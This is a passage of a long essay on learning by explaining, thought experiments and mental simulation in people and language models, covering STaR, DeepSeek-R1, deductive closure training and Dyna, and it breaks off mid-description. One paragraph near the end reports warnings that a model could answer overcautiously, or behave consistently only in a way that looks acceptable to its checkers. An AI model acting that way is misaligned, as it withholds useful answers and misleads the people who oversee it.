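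People who explained why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud about them or studied them however they liked. Every group had the same evidence, the robots and their labels, and the explainers received no feedback. Williams and Lombrozo argue that a good explanation shows how a particular case follows from a general pattern. "It has a square body" is a poor explanation of a robot's type if another robot of the same type has a round one, so explainers keep looking for a better explanation.

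But explaining can hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn to sort vehicles into two categories, with feedback after each guess. For some people, a pattern in the vehicles' features predicted every answer. For others, the pattern had exceptions, so they could get everything right only by learning about the individual vehicles. In this second group, people who explained the categories made more errors than people who thought aloud. They kept applying the pattern to vehicles that did not fit it, despite the feedback. Explaining could also impair learning in a second experiment, in which people learned about other people instead of vehicles.

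The same tendency thus helps people find a rule that covers everything but hinders them when there isn't one. This suggests another reason why the participants who learned fictional facts gained nothing from explaining, since arbitrary facts have no common pattern to find.

### The STaR algorithm

The closest counterpart in language models is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which Zelikman and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-J on its own rationales. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer. When GPT-J got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for a new rationale. Each round of training started again from the original model, which reduced the risk of overfitting to the model's own earlier text. It still benefited from the previous round, because a better model had written the new rationales.

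One question is what a person could use to carry a small dog, and the options include a swimming pool, a basket and a backyard. A useful rationale might be that the answer must be something that can hold a dog, and that baskets are designed to hold things. If GPT-J had chosen the backyard, the researchers would have given it the correct answer, the basket, and asked for a rationale. McEldoon and colleagues did something similar with the children. A child who got a problem wrong found out the right answer and then had to explain how someone might have reached it.

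The hints matter because a model otherwise learns only from questions it can already answer. In a test on adding numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after one round of training with hints it got 32%. After 16 rounds, it reached 89.5% across all lengths. A copy trained on 10,000 sums without written working reached 76.3%.

However, the method needs a model that already has some ability. Zelikman and colleagues report that GPT-2, a smaller and weaker model, could not start the loop even in arithmetic. On a set of school math word problems, GPT-J scored 5.8% when trained on answers alone and only 10.7% with STaR. We would expect this if training on rationales mainly draws out an ability that a model already has to some degree.

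The good physics students noticed on their own when they had not understood a line, but GPT-J did not have to, because the researchers checked its answers against a key. STaR is therefore an assisted case, like the experiment with the children, and is evidence that a model can benefit from its own explanations only when something else sorts them.

The answer key also checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, a model that guesses at random will be right one time in five, and the researchers will keep whatever reasoning it wrote. Hinted rationales have the same problem, because a model that has been given the answer can invent reasoning that leads to it. People's self-explanations are sometimes wrong too, but the students who read about the heart went on to read further sentences that could expose their mistakes.

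### What has replaced STaR

By 2026, developers had largely replaced this loop with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. An influential example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, the developers gave the model no example rationales at all. It wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer a score *r*, mainly for being correct. The training then used each answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

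*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four answers out of 16 are right and each right answer scores one point, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the right answers and away from the wrong ones, whereas STaR discards the wrong ones. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and the model began to write longer chains of thought and re-examine its steps. It still depended on known answers, though, so it is no purer a case of learning by thinking than STaR.

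Another successor is more like a student reading a textbook. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Zelikman, Harik and colleagues had a model write short hidden rationales at every point in ordinary web text, and rewarded the rationales that made the actual continuation more probable. After this training, the model's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 36.3% to 47.2%, although it had not trained on that test. No one had to supply answers because the rationales were checked against the text that followed, much as the boy who was wrong about the lungs could check his explanation against later sentences.

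A model can learn without any outside check only if it judges its own explanations, as Lee and Liang's models did. Evidence that explaining helps does not show that a model can judge its explanations reliably.

### When thinking makes things worse

If explaining helps models for the same reasons that it helps people, it might also harm them on the same kinds of task. Liu, Geng, Lombrozo and colleagues tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). They gave language models versions of six kinds of task that psychologists had found people do worse when they deliberate or put things into words, and compared the models' performance with and without a chain of thought. They did not train the models, so the experiment covers only the effects of reasoning in context.

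The models also did worse on three kinds of task when they reasoned first. One was a version of the vehicle experiment, in which a model went through a list of ten vehicles repeatedly to learn their categories, getting feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the category of most but not all of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had its own license plate, so the model could succeed by memorizing each plate's category. OpenAI's GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Like the people who explained, it had trouble abandoning a rule that worked for most of the vehicles.

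In another task, the models saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. People often do this well by feel and worse when they try to state the rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. The remaining task was recognizing faces. Describing a face can make people worse at picking it out afterwards, and chain of thought had a similar effect on models that can process images. All of these models are several generations old, so current models may not show losses of the same size.

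The parallel failed on the other three kinds of task. When people first explain how a set of statements could be true, they become worse at noticing that the statements contradict each other. For the models, a chain of thought often improved performance on such problems, partly because their direct answers were so poor. (Explaining how statements could fit together is also a narrower activity than reasoning about whether they do.)

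Another of these tasks was a version of the puzzle about tilting cups, on which people do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason about it. Chain of thought made no clear difference to the models' performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people draw on their experience of handling objects when they imagine pouring, and that the models lacked this experience. If a model lacks the intuition that comes from such experience, reasoning in words can't interfere with it.

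The last task was to choose the best of several apartments from a long list of their good and bad points. People who deliberate can do worse here because they can't keep all the details in mind and give too much weight to the few they remember. The models had the whole list in context and could go back to any item, and chain of thought improved the choice for some of them.

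## Thought experiments and contradictions among one's own beliefs

People who try to explain how a zipper works often find that they know less than they thought. People can also discover that two of their beliefs cannot both be true by doing a thought experiment, in which they imagine a situation and work out what would happen. The best-known example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies, which he published in 1638.

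### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle taught that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a small stone to a large one and letting the pair fall. His argument has three premises:

1. A heavier body falls faster than a lighter one.
2. If someone ties a slow body to a fast one, the slow one holds the fast one back, so the pair falls at a speed between the two.
3. The two stones tied together form one body, which weighs more than the large stone alone.

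Premises 1 and 3 imply that the pair falls faster than the large stone. But premise 1 also implies that the small stone is slower than the large one, so by premise 2 the pair falls more slowly than the large stone. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher James Robert Brown writes this as H + L > H and H + L < H, where H is the large stone, L is the small one, and > means "falls faster than". These can't both be true, so at least one premise is false, and a person can work this out without dropping a stone.

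Galileo gave up premise 1, but logic alone did not force him to. An Aristotelian could have rejected premise 3 instead, answering that two stones on a string are still two bodies. John Norton, a philosopher of science, points out in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that when any argument ends in a contradiction, someone can restore consistency by dropping any of the premises. Each choice leaves them with a different set of beliefs.

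Galileo's case is famous because it also seems to establish a new law, that all bodies fall at the same speed. In an earlier paper, which El Skaf (2018) discusses in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, Norton argued that this step needs a hidden assumption, namely that a body's speed depends only on its weight. With that assumption, the law does follow. Two equal bricks fall at the same speed, so if someone ties them together, the pair must fall at a speed between two equal speeds, which is that same speed. But the pair weighs twice as much as one brick. A third brick changes nothing either, so if *v*(*w*) is the speed of a body of weight *w*,

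*v*(*w*) = *v*(2*w*) = *v*(3*w*) = …

The bricks can be as small as we like, so we can combine them to get arbitrarily close to any weight. Unless a tiny change in weight can make the speed jump, the speed must be the same for all weights.

Without the assumption, the law does not follow. If speed depends on density instead, there is no contradiction, because two lead balls tied together are no denser than one. A lead ball tied to a wooden one has an intermediate density, so the pair would fall at an intermediate speed, as premise 2 requires. El Skaf traces the thought experiment to a manuscript of about 1590, in which Galileo used it against Aristotle and then argued that a body's speed depends on how much denser it is than the air or water around it. By 1638 he had replaced this theory with an incompatible one, but he kept the thought experiment. Both times, he applied it only to bodies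 made of the same material. El Skaf concludes that Galileo used it to rule out weight as a cause of differences in speed, which left density as a separate question.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Norton believes that every thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. He reasons that pure thought can only transform what a person already knows, and that the only reliable way to transform it is to argue from premises to a conclusion. He claims that we can rewrite any successful thought experiment as an argument, and that a person who carries one out is carrying out an argument, perhaps with some premises unstated. *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment* supports the first claim for Galileo's thought experiment, which it reduces to a general argument that doesn't mention particular stones.

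An advantage of Norton's account is that it explains how thought experiments go wrong. For example, if an engineer doubles a helicopter rotor's radius and halves its speed of rotation, the lift stays the same under some simple assumptions. Repeating this without end gives an infinitely large rotor that stands still yet produces lift. But a rotor that stands still produces no lift at any size. We can find the mistake by going through the steps of the first argument, which fails at the limit because lift requires moving air and no air moves there.

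Brown replies that even if a thought experiment can be rewritten as an argument, this does not show that people think that way. Even if our judgments of who is bigger always agreed with a count of molecules, that would not mean we count molecules. He thinks that in a few cases, including Galileo's, people perceive a law of nature directly, with the mind's eye, much as he believes mathematicians perceive abstract objects. He argues that Galileo moved from Aristotle's theory to his own without any new observation, and that the new theory is not a truth of logic. For example, the speed at which bodies fall might have depended on their color. The argument would then have failed, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing.

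However, Brown's point about color also counts against his view. The assumption that speed depends only on weight excludes both color and density, and that assumption is a claim about the world. In 1590 Galileo imagined nearly the same scene and went on to defend a false law. Norton adds that we know when eyesight is unreliable, for instance in dim light, but have no similar signs that a perception of laws is unreliable. If Brown were right, something new would enter the mind during a thought experiment, so it would not be learning by thinking alone.

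Kuhn argues that a thought experiment can teach people about their own concepts by showing them where those concepts conflict. Galileo used thought experiments to make Aristotelians separate a body's average speed from its speed at a given instant, which they had confused. Norton accepts that thought experiments can do this but thinks argument alone is enough. For example, mathematicians had assumed that every property defines a set. They gave this up after Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would have to both be a member of itself and not be one.

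The philosophers Tamar Gendler and Nancy Nersessian give imagination a larger role. According to Gendler, people ask themselves what they would expect to happen in the imagined case, and their answer can draw on experience they have never put into words. Nersessian thinks they build a mental model of the situation and manipulate it. Brown retells an example that the physicist Ernst Mach admired, in which a chain lies over two smooth slopes of different steepness. Most people can't say whether the chain will slide. But if they imagine joining its ends with more links to make a loop, they see that if it started to slide it would have to slide forever, and they know from experience that this does not happen.

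Norton objects that people can imagine anything. He can vividly picture an electric motor turning a generator that powers the motor, with a meter showing electricity to spare, but such a machine is impossible. He also suggests that a mental model is a kind of argument, because its structure works like a rule of logic. Someone who pictures a fork to the left of a plate and a knife to the right of it can see that the fork is to the left of the knife, and the same holds for any three objects in that arrangement.

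Apart from Brown, these philosophers can all agree that a thought experiment makes stored information usable. They disagree about how, which Norton recognizes is partly a question for psychology. If people learn by arguing, those who know the premises should be able to give the argument. If they learn from contradictions among their beliefs, they should notice the contradictions. If they learn by imagining, they may correctly predict an event that one of their stated beliefs rules out.

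### Children and a grain of rice

Many six-year-olds say that a single grain of rice weighs nothing. Bascandziev and Carey (2022), in *Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments*, tried to change this belief in 119 children of about six and seven. For half of them, an experimenter balanced a card on a support made of six popsicle sticks and added grains of rice to one side until the card toppled, at about nine grains. She repeated this with a support three sticks wide, which took about four grains, and then with a single stick, which took one. The other children saw the card and the supports but only imagined adding the rice.

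The children who imagined it guessed that toppling the card would take about 17, nine and three grains on the three supports. They overestimated, but they understood that a narrower support would need fewer grains. For the single stick, 51 of the 60 said that one grain would topple the card. Shortly before, at least 23 of those 51 had said that a grain weighs nothing.

Of the children who at first said that a grain weighs nothing, 25 of 32 changed their minds after the imagined version and 24 of 34 after the real one. Five children changed their minds in the other direction after the imagined version, and one did after the real one. About four fifths of each group ended up saying that a grain weighs something. The children also became somewhat more likely to say that a grain of sugar and a small piece of playdough weigh something, although neither had come up in the experiment.

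Every child in this study had one version or the other, so some might have changed their answers just because an adult asked twice. *The Mind Lab* describes a similar study of 100 children, aged about seven, that included a group with no lessons. Children who learned physics through real or imagined experiments improved, with no significant difference between the two kinds of lesson, while those with no lessons did not. Bascandziev, Brod and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from thought experiments in early childhood*, worked with 70 children aged six to nine, many of whom think that a heavier object displaces more water than a larger one. One of two groups imagined an extreme case, designed to remind them that two solid things can't be in the same place at once. Neither group got feedback, but the children who imagined the extreme case did better, even on questions quite unlike the ones they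 had practiced. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to pure learning by thinking, although an adult chose the case to imagine.

None of the children in the rice study seem to have learned by reasoning through an argument or by noticing a contradiction. Nearly all of them knew that adding zeros gives zero, so they could have reasoned that a grain must weigh something because a pile does, but none of them said this. No child remarked that the toppling card conflicted with what they had said earlier, even when the experimenter asked them to compare their answers. But young children may notice more than they can report.

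The children's explanations fit the idea that they learned from the imagined event. After imagining the card, a third of them pointed to evidence such as the toppling to explain why a grain weighs something, compared with 3% before. This explanation is also a short argument, but its premise came from imagination. The results therefore support Gendler's view of where the information came from and are compatible with Norton's view of what people then do with it. Very few children concluded that everything made of matter weighs something, although a full argument would have allowed that conclusion.

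### Adults who contradict themselves

Bascandziev (2020), in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, gave 575 adults two sets of questions about motion to find out what they do with contradictory beliefs. In one question from the first set, a train is moving at a constant 100 miles per hour when a claw on the ceiling lets go of a ball. The ball lands directly below the claw, because it keeps the forward speed it shared with the train, but many people say it lands further back. On average, people answered 2.32 of the four questions correctly.

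The second set concerned forces on people's own bodies. For example, would someone standing at the equator feel a backward push because the Earth is spinning at about 1,000 miles per hour? Most people know that they wouldn't. Participants averaged 3.29 out of four on this set and were more confident in their answers. Both sets depend on the same law of physics, that a body needs no force to keep moving at a constant speed, so many participants had applied the law in one set and denied it in the other.

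Then everyone answered the first set again. One group got no prompt. Before the second set, Bascandziev told another group to think about how their new answers bore on their earlier ones. After the second set, a third group read a statement that spelled out what followed from that set.

| Group | Correct before (of 4) | Correct after (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 2.37 | 2.43 |
| Told to consider the implications | 2.35 | 2.75 |
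| Read the inference | 2.23 | 2.61 |

The group without a prompt did not improve significantly, although they had answered all the same questions. The other two groups improved by about ten percentage points. The third group is not a pure case of learning by thinking, because the statement came close to giving them the answer. Even so, 74% of them agreed with the statement, but only 65% of their final answers were right. Bascandziev taught the second group no physics and told them only that the two sets were connected, but that hint seems to have been what they needed.

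A later study, *Thought Experiments as an Error Detection and Correction Tool* (2024), extended this work to 1,149 people in two experiments. The more explicitly people reasoned about the results of the thought experiments and the relations between them, the more they revised their beliefs. It also mattered whether they imagined forces on their own bodies or on other objects.

Kuhn was right that a contradiction can lead people to revise their beliefs, but they first have to compare the two beliefs. The unprompted adults held both without revising either. This is again a problem of accessibility, since they could easily use each belief to answer the questions it applied to, but not to check the other belief.

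### How a model can search for its own contradictions

Language models contradict themselves too. In Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues' *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), the explanation is that ordinary training makes the statements in the training text more probable, but not necessarily the consequences of those statements. A model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may still answer correctly if the context includes the years of his birth and death. The researchers had a model do this kind of reasoning ahead of time and then trained it on the results:

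1. The model writes some factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes other statements that follow from it and some that contradict it.
3. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
4. A program finds the most probable way of labeling the statements true or false that respects the logical links.
5. Further training makes the statements with the label "true" more probable.

In step 4 the program gives each set of labels *T* the score

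*c*(*T*) · *p*(*t*₁ | *r*₁) · *p*(*t*₂ | *r*₂) · …

where *p*(*t*₁ | *r*₁) is the probability that the model gives to label *t*₁ for statement *r*₁. The factor *c*(*T*) is one if the labels respect the links and zero if they do not.

For example, suppose a model starts with the children's claim that a grain of rice weighs nothing, and gives it a probability of 0.6. From this it infers that a pile of rice weighs nothing (0.05). It also writes a contradicting claim, that a grain of rice can tip a balanced card (0.8). If the program labeled each statement separately, it would call the first true, the second false and the third true, which is roughly what the children believed. But if the first claim is true, the second must be true and the third must be false. Of the eight possible sets of labels, five are consistent with these links. The table shows those five and the set that labeling each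 statement separately would produce.

| A grain weighs nothing | A pile weighs nothing | A grain can tip a card | Consistent | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | No | 0.456 |
| False | False | True | Yes | 0.304 |
| False | False | False | Yes | 0.076 |
| False | True | True | Yes | 0.016 |
| True | True | False | Yes | 0.006 |
| False | True | False | Yes | 0.004 |

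The program chooses the second row, because 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.304 is the highest product among the consistent sets. The model thus ends up rejecting its original claim, although it had thought the claim more likely true than false. (The program checks only the links to the original claim, which is why it accepts the fourth row, where a grain can tip a card but a pile weighs nothing.)

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Before training, it correctly judged 71.7% of the claims in CREAK, a set of true and false statements about people and things. After training on 586 statements that it had written and labeled itself, it judged 83.5% correctly. The model produced all of the training text except a few examples that the researchers wrote into the instructions, so this is close to a pure case of a model learning from its own outputs.

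It is less clear how much of the gain came from resolving contradictions. Without the consistency step, the model reached 77.5%. When the researchers trained it only on the original claims it had already rated as likely, it reached 80.0%, and scores varied by several points between runs. They also tested pairs of claims such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The untrained model accepted both claims in 34.4% of the pairs. Training on the likely claims alone reduced this to 20.4%, almost as low as the 19.2% reached with the full method.

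The clearest evidence that a model can gain from working out implications comes from a test that supplied the starting facts. Researchers had found that a model trained on a sentence such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often fails to name Karen Lawrence's child. Llama-2-7B answered 2.2% of such reversed questions correctly after ordinary training, and 48.3% when it also trained on implications it had written itself. The original sentences contained all the information needed, but the model could use it in only one direction until it had written some of it in reverse.

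The procedure makes the model look for related statements, whereas the unprompted adults had to notice for themselves that two of their beliefs were related. But when the researchers checked 100 of the implications and contradictions the model wrote in one experiment, they found only 74 valid. In another experiment, the model started from the made-up fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and inferred that he was born there.

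### Training for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should make consistency a general goal of training. Developers now usually score each answer separately, which hides some kinds of failure. For instance, a model may agree with one user who says that the flavoring MSG is safe and with another who says that it is harmful, and each answer can look reasonable until someone compares the two.

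Their proposal is to score related answers together. A function φ equals 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not, and training maximizes

*L* + λ · E[φ],

where *L* is the usual training goal, E[φ] is the average consistency score over many groups of related questions, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They regard Deductive Closure Training as one example of this approach. They also argue that a model can judge whether two answers agree more easily than it can produce consistent answers in the first place, so models could do much of the scoring themselves.

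Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed that models could improve by fixing inconsistencies in what they believe. This would not require correct answers to check against, because a model can generate any number of statements and compare them, and when two contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. But the contradiction alone does not show which one, whereas AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to determine which side had won.

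### Consistent but false

In the rice example, five sets of labels were consistent but only one was true. The program found the true one because the model gave fairly high probabilities to the claims that a pile of rice weighs something and that a grain can tip a card. Suppose the model instead gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a grain weighs nothing, 0.4 to the claim that a pile weighs nothing, and 0.3 to the claim that a grain can tip a card. The most probable consistent set is now that a grain weighs nothing, a pile weighs nothing, and a grain cannot tip a card, with a product of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252. All three labels are wrong. The model gave only 0.4 to the claim that a pile weighs nothing, but removing the contradiction would make it train on that claim as a fact.

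Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method could preserve false beliefs in some areas, and that someone could use it to teach a model a consistent set of falsehoods. They also prove that training on generated facts cannot make a model less likely to answer a given question correctly, provided that two conditions hold. First, the related facts that the model generates must be right with a probability of at least *p*\*. Second, seeing a correct related fact must on average multiply the model's chance of answering the question correctly by at least 1/*p*\*. In that case

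*p*(correct after training) ≥ *p*\* · *p*(correct, given a correct related fact) ≥ *p*(correct before training).

For example, if the related facts are right 80% of the time, a correct one has to raise the model's chance of a right answer from 40% to at least 50%, because 0.8 × 50% is 40%. The proof applies to a simplified version of the method that leaves out the consistency check, so the guarantee depends on the model already being right about most related facts.

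People also depend on their more confident beliefs being correct. The adults in Bascandziev's study changed their answers toward the beliefs they were more confident about, which were mostly correct because Bascandziev had chosen questions that bodily experience would help them answer. But on one of those questions, a third of the adults gave the wrong answer. Anyone who was wrong in the same way on both sets of questions had no contradiction to find.

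A model can also become consistent without learning anything. Pres and colleagues mention models that answer so cautiously that they never contradict themselves, and recommend combining consistency with training that rewards helpful and specific answers. They also warn that a model could learn to behave consistently in a way that only looks acceptable to the people checking it.

Comparing more beliefs makes an error easier to find, but only if some of the other beliefs are correct and relevant. Galileo's theory of 1590, that denser bodies fall faster, was consistent with his thought experiment, because tying bodies together never makes them denser than the densest one. But the theory also implied that a lead ball should fall through air many times faster than a wooden one, so anyone could have found the mistake by dropping both from a tower.

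## Mental simulation

The children who imagined grains of rice toppling a card were using mental simulation, which Aronowitz and Lombrozo define as answering a question by imagining something and then judging the result. A person can often answer the same question with a rule, such as the one about gears, but simulation might give them an answer that none of the rules they already know would.

### Evidence that people simulate

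A correct answer does not show which method a person used. Mary Hegarty, in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004), reviewed several ways to tell, including timing people. When researchers asked whether a knob on one gear would fit into a groove on another as the two turned, response times rose in proportion to the angle the gears had to turn. Real gears turning at a steady speed would show the same pattern, but applying a rule should take about the same time at any angle. The participants did not know what pattern to expect, so they were probably not producing it to please the researchers. The pattern is not universal, since people stopped relying on imagery when researchers taught them an analytic method or showed them a schematic diagram instead of a realistic picture.

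Another way is to give people a second task to do at the same time. Keeping a spatial pattern in mind interfered with mechanical reasoning more than keeping words in mind did. People who are good at mechanical reasoning also tend to have high spatial ability, but not especially high verbal ability.

People seem to work out a machine's movements one at a time, in causal order, rather than picturing them all at once. Hegarty showed people a rope running through three pulleys and asked which way one of the pulleys would turn. They answered fastest for the top pulley and slowest for the lowest, which is last in the chain of causes that starts with the pull on the rope. They looked at the pulley they were asked about and the parts that moved it, but not at parts further along the chain.

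### Knowledge that people cannot state

Most people get the puzzle about tilting a wide and a narrow cup wrong until they imagine pouring, and their imagined tilts suggest where the extra knowledge comes from. The tilts bore no systematic relation to the answers people gave in words, so people were not just acting out what they already believed. The tilts also depended on things that a picture of a cup would not include. People tilted further if they imagined molasses instead of water, and said they were allowing for its slow flow. If they lay down, with the cup in the same position relative to their bodies, they could no longer get the answer right, because they couldn't ignore the actual direction of gravity.

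Years of seeing and handling objects have adjusted people's perception and movement to regularities like these, and imagining draws on that experience. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* gives two more examples. People made wrong predictions about friction when they reasoned in the abstract, but correct ones when they imagined pushing the object. People who could imagine a ball falling off a ledge correctly estimated how long it would take to land from the height alone, while the estimates of those who did not use imagery also depended on the ball's sideways speed.

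People often can't tell what an answer from mental simulation depended on, which makes mistakes hard to notice. Someone who draws an inference has some idea which premises support it but, as Aronowitz and Lombrozo point out, someone who simulates may not even know whether the answer came from their sense of movement or from visual imagination.

### When simulation fails

In one documented failure, people judge two events to be more likely than one of them alone. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely a certain event was, or how likely it was that two events would both happen. The answers should obey

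*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*B*),

since *B* happens every time that *A* and *B* both happen. But the 60 people in the first experiment consistently gave the pair a higher probability than the single event, and a second experiment with 180 people extended the result.

Someone who imagined the whole scene many times and counted the outcomes could not make this mistake. A follow-up, *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), found that people also lose track of which object is which and get the order of events wrong, and concluded that the theory of mental simulation has serious limits. Bass and colleagues (2022) propose instead that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. People might then include a block when the question mentions both a ball and the block, but leave it out when the question mentions only the ball. This would fit the pulley experiment,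 in which people ignored the parts that did not affect their answer. It would also mean that someone can simulate a scene correctly and still get a wrong answer because they left something out.

### Learning to like someone by imagining them

In the examples so far, people have used simulation to answer a question. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeated imagining also teaches people the way repeated experience does. Each participant listed people they knew, and the researchers picked six the participant felt fairly neutral about. Two of the six became "high-reward" acquaintances and two became "low-reward" ones. The other two did not appear in the task and served as a comparison.

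On each of 96 trials, a participant in a brain scanner chose between two acquaintances, trying to pick the one who would be more pleasant to imagine. A sentence then described a scene with that person, such as the person wishing the participant a happy birthday or returning their bicycle broken. The participant imagined the scene for eight seconds and rated how pleasant it was. Each choice was between a high-reward acquaintance, whose scenes were pleasant 80% of the time, and a low-reward one, whose scenes were pleasant 30% of the time.

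The researchers recruited 50 people and analyzed data from 49, because one fell asleep in the scanner. Participants came to choose the high-reward acquaintances more often. Their liking for these acquaintances also increased relative to the two they had not imagined, and participants with a stronger preference tended to show a larger increase (a correlation of 0.40). Participants' liking for the low-reward acquaintances did not change.

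To explain the choices, Dabas and colleagues used a standard model of learning from reward. Each acquaintance has a value *Q*, which starts at 0.5 and changes after every imagined scene:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

Here *r* is 1 if the participant found the scene pleasant and 0 if not, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference *r* − *Q* is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the scene was than expected. If α is 0.2, one pleasant scene raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, and another raises it to 0.68. The second increase is smaller because the second scene was less surprising. This model best fit the choices of 32 of the 49 participants. A model in which people simply tend to repeat their earlier choices was better for 11 others, and a combination of the two was best for the remaining six.

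The scans provided similar evidence. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to real unexpected rewards, rose and fell with the model's prediction error. When the error was larger, this activity was also more closely coupled with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, where the pattern depended on which acquaintance the participant was imagining. Dabas and colleagues conclude that imagined and real rewards train people's preferences through the same mechanism. The scan results are correlations, but they are what we would expect if this conclusion were true.

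The researchers supplied the scenes, so this is not a pure case of learning by thinking. Just reading a pleasant sentence next to someone's name might make a person like them more, and no comparison group only read the sentences. There is indirect evidence that imagining mattered. Activity in the striatum fitted a response lasting the full eight seconds better than a brief reaction to the sentence. Among scenes with high-reward acquaintances, those that were more vivid, judging by the scans, also got stronger ratings.

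The participants also probably gained no knowledge about their acquaintances, because the scenes were random and contained no evidence about what either person was like. They did learn which names tended to come with pleasant sentences, but they learned this by observing the sentences. The increase in liking was therefore only a change in preference. Outside the laboratory, however, someone who imagines a long car journey with a colleague may draw on memories of how that colleague behaves, and realize for the first time that they would find the trip exhausting. The experiment replaced such memories with random scenes, much as the experiment on Greece and Thailand had people explain a choice they never made.

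The mechanism works even when the imagined events are unrealistic. Dabas and colleagues warn that people with anxiety or depression, who learn more readily from bad outcomes, may prolong their condition by imagining such outcomes, because no real event corrects what they imagine.

### Mental practice

Whether someone likes an acquaintance has no right answer, but a tennis serve either lands in or it doesn't. Studies of mental practice, in which people rehearse a movement without making it, can therefore measure whether imagining improves anything. Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020), in *Does mental practice still enhance performance?*, combined 37 studies from 1995 to 2018. After they examined publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often, they found a correlation of *r* = 0.131 between mental practice and performance. We can convert this into a difference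 between two equal groups:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.26.

The average person who practiced mentally would do about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the average for people who didn't, and better than about 60% of them.

Other estimates are higher. According to *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning*, a 1994 meta-analysis found effects of 0.53 for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Imagery Practice on Athletes' Performance*, found an effect of 0.5 across 86 studies with 3,593 athletes. But they rated this evidence as low quality, partly because most of the studies did not mention blinding and there were signs of publication bias. The smaller figure is probably safer.

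Studies of mental practice need a fair control too, since people who practice mentally also spend time attending to the task. *A theoretical perspective on action consequences in action imagery* (Rieger, Boe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Ingram and colleagues that included one. Everyone watched complicated patterns of movement. One group then reproduced them, another imagined reproducing them, and a third only counted the changes of direction. After five sessions, those who had imagined the movements performed them better than those who had only watched and counted, but not as well as those who had physically practiced. The participants had to see the patterns to learn them, but the group that imagined had no feedback from actual movements, so imagining must have added something.

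Rieger and colleagues explain this with a forward model, which the brain uses to predict what a movement will do. When a person starts to move, the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the result before sensory feedback arrives. When a person only imagines moving, the brain holds back the movement but can still predict its result, which the person can then compare with the one they wanted.

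If this is right, people should make mistakes in their imagination, and they do. People who imagine throwing darts report some misses. Their imagined throws are more accurate than their real ones, but people whose real darts tend to land to one side of the target also tend to imagine them landing on that side. People probably don't know their own bias well enough to fake this.

A conference abstract, *The commission and correction of errors drives learning in motor imagery*, reports a more direct test. Over five sessions, participants imagined tracing shapes with an arm and rated their accuracy from 1 to 10 after each attempt. One shape was repeated and the others were random. Ratings improved only for the repeated shape. When participants then physically traced the shapes, those whose ratings for the repeated shape had started low and then improved did better than those whose ratings had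 been high from the start. This suggests that people learn by noticing and correcting imagined errors. However, participants rated themselves, and people who judge themselves strictly might also be better at learning movements.

The comparison can only be as good as the prediction. Aronowitz and Lombrozo consider a golfer who always expects the ball to land further left than it does. The golfer can adjust an imagined swing until the imagined ball lands on the target, but has to hit a real ball and see where it lands to discover that the expectation is wrong. Mental practice can thus improve an action as judged by the person's own predictions, but the person needs real experience to correct them.

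### Dyna

In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a program called Dyna that learns from both real and imagined experience. Dyna is an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions in an environment and receives rewards. As it acts, it builds a model of the environment and uses the model to simulate more steps to learn from. Lombrozo compares such methods to a person who uses an intuitive theory to imagine events and then learns from them.

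The agent keeps a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates how much reward will follow. After a step that brings reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, it changes the value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ].

This is the rule that Dabas and colleagues used, with one addition. The agent counts not only the immediate reward but also the value of the best action *a*′ available in the next state. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Dyna then repeats four steps:

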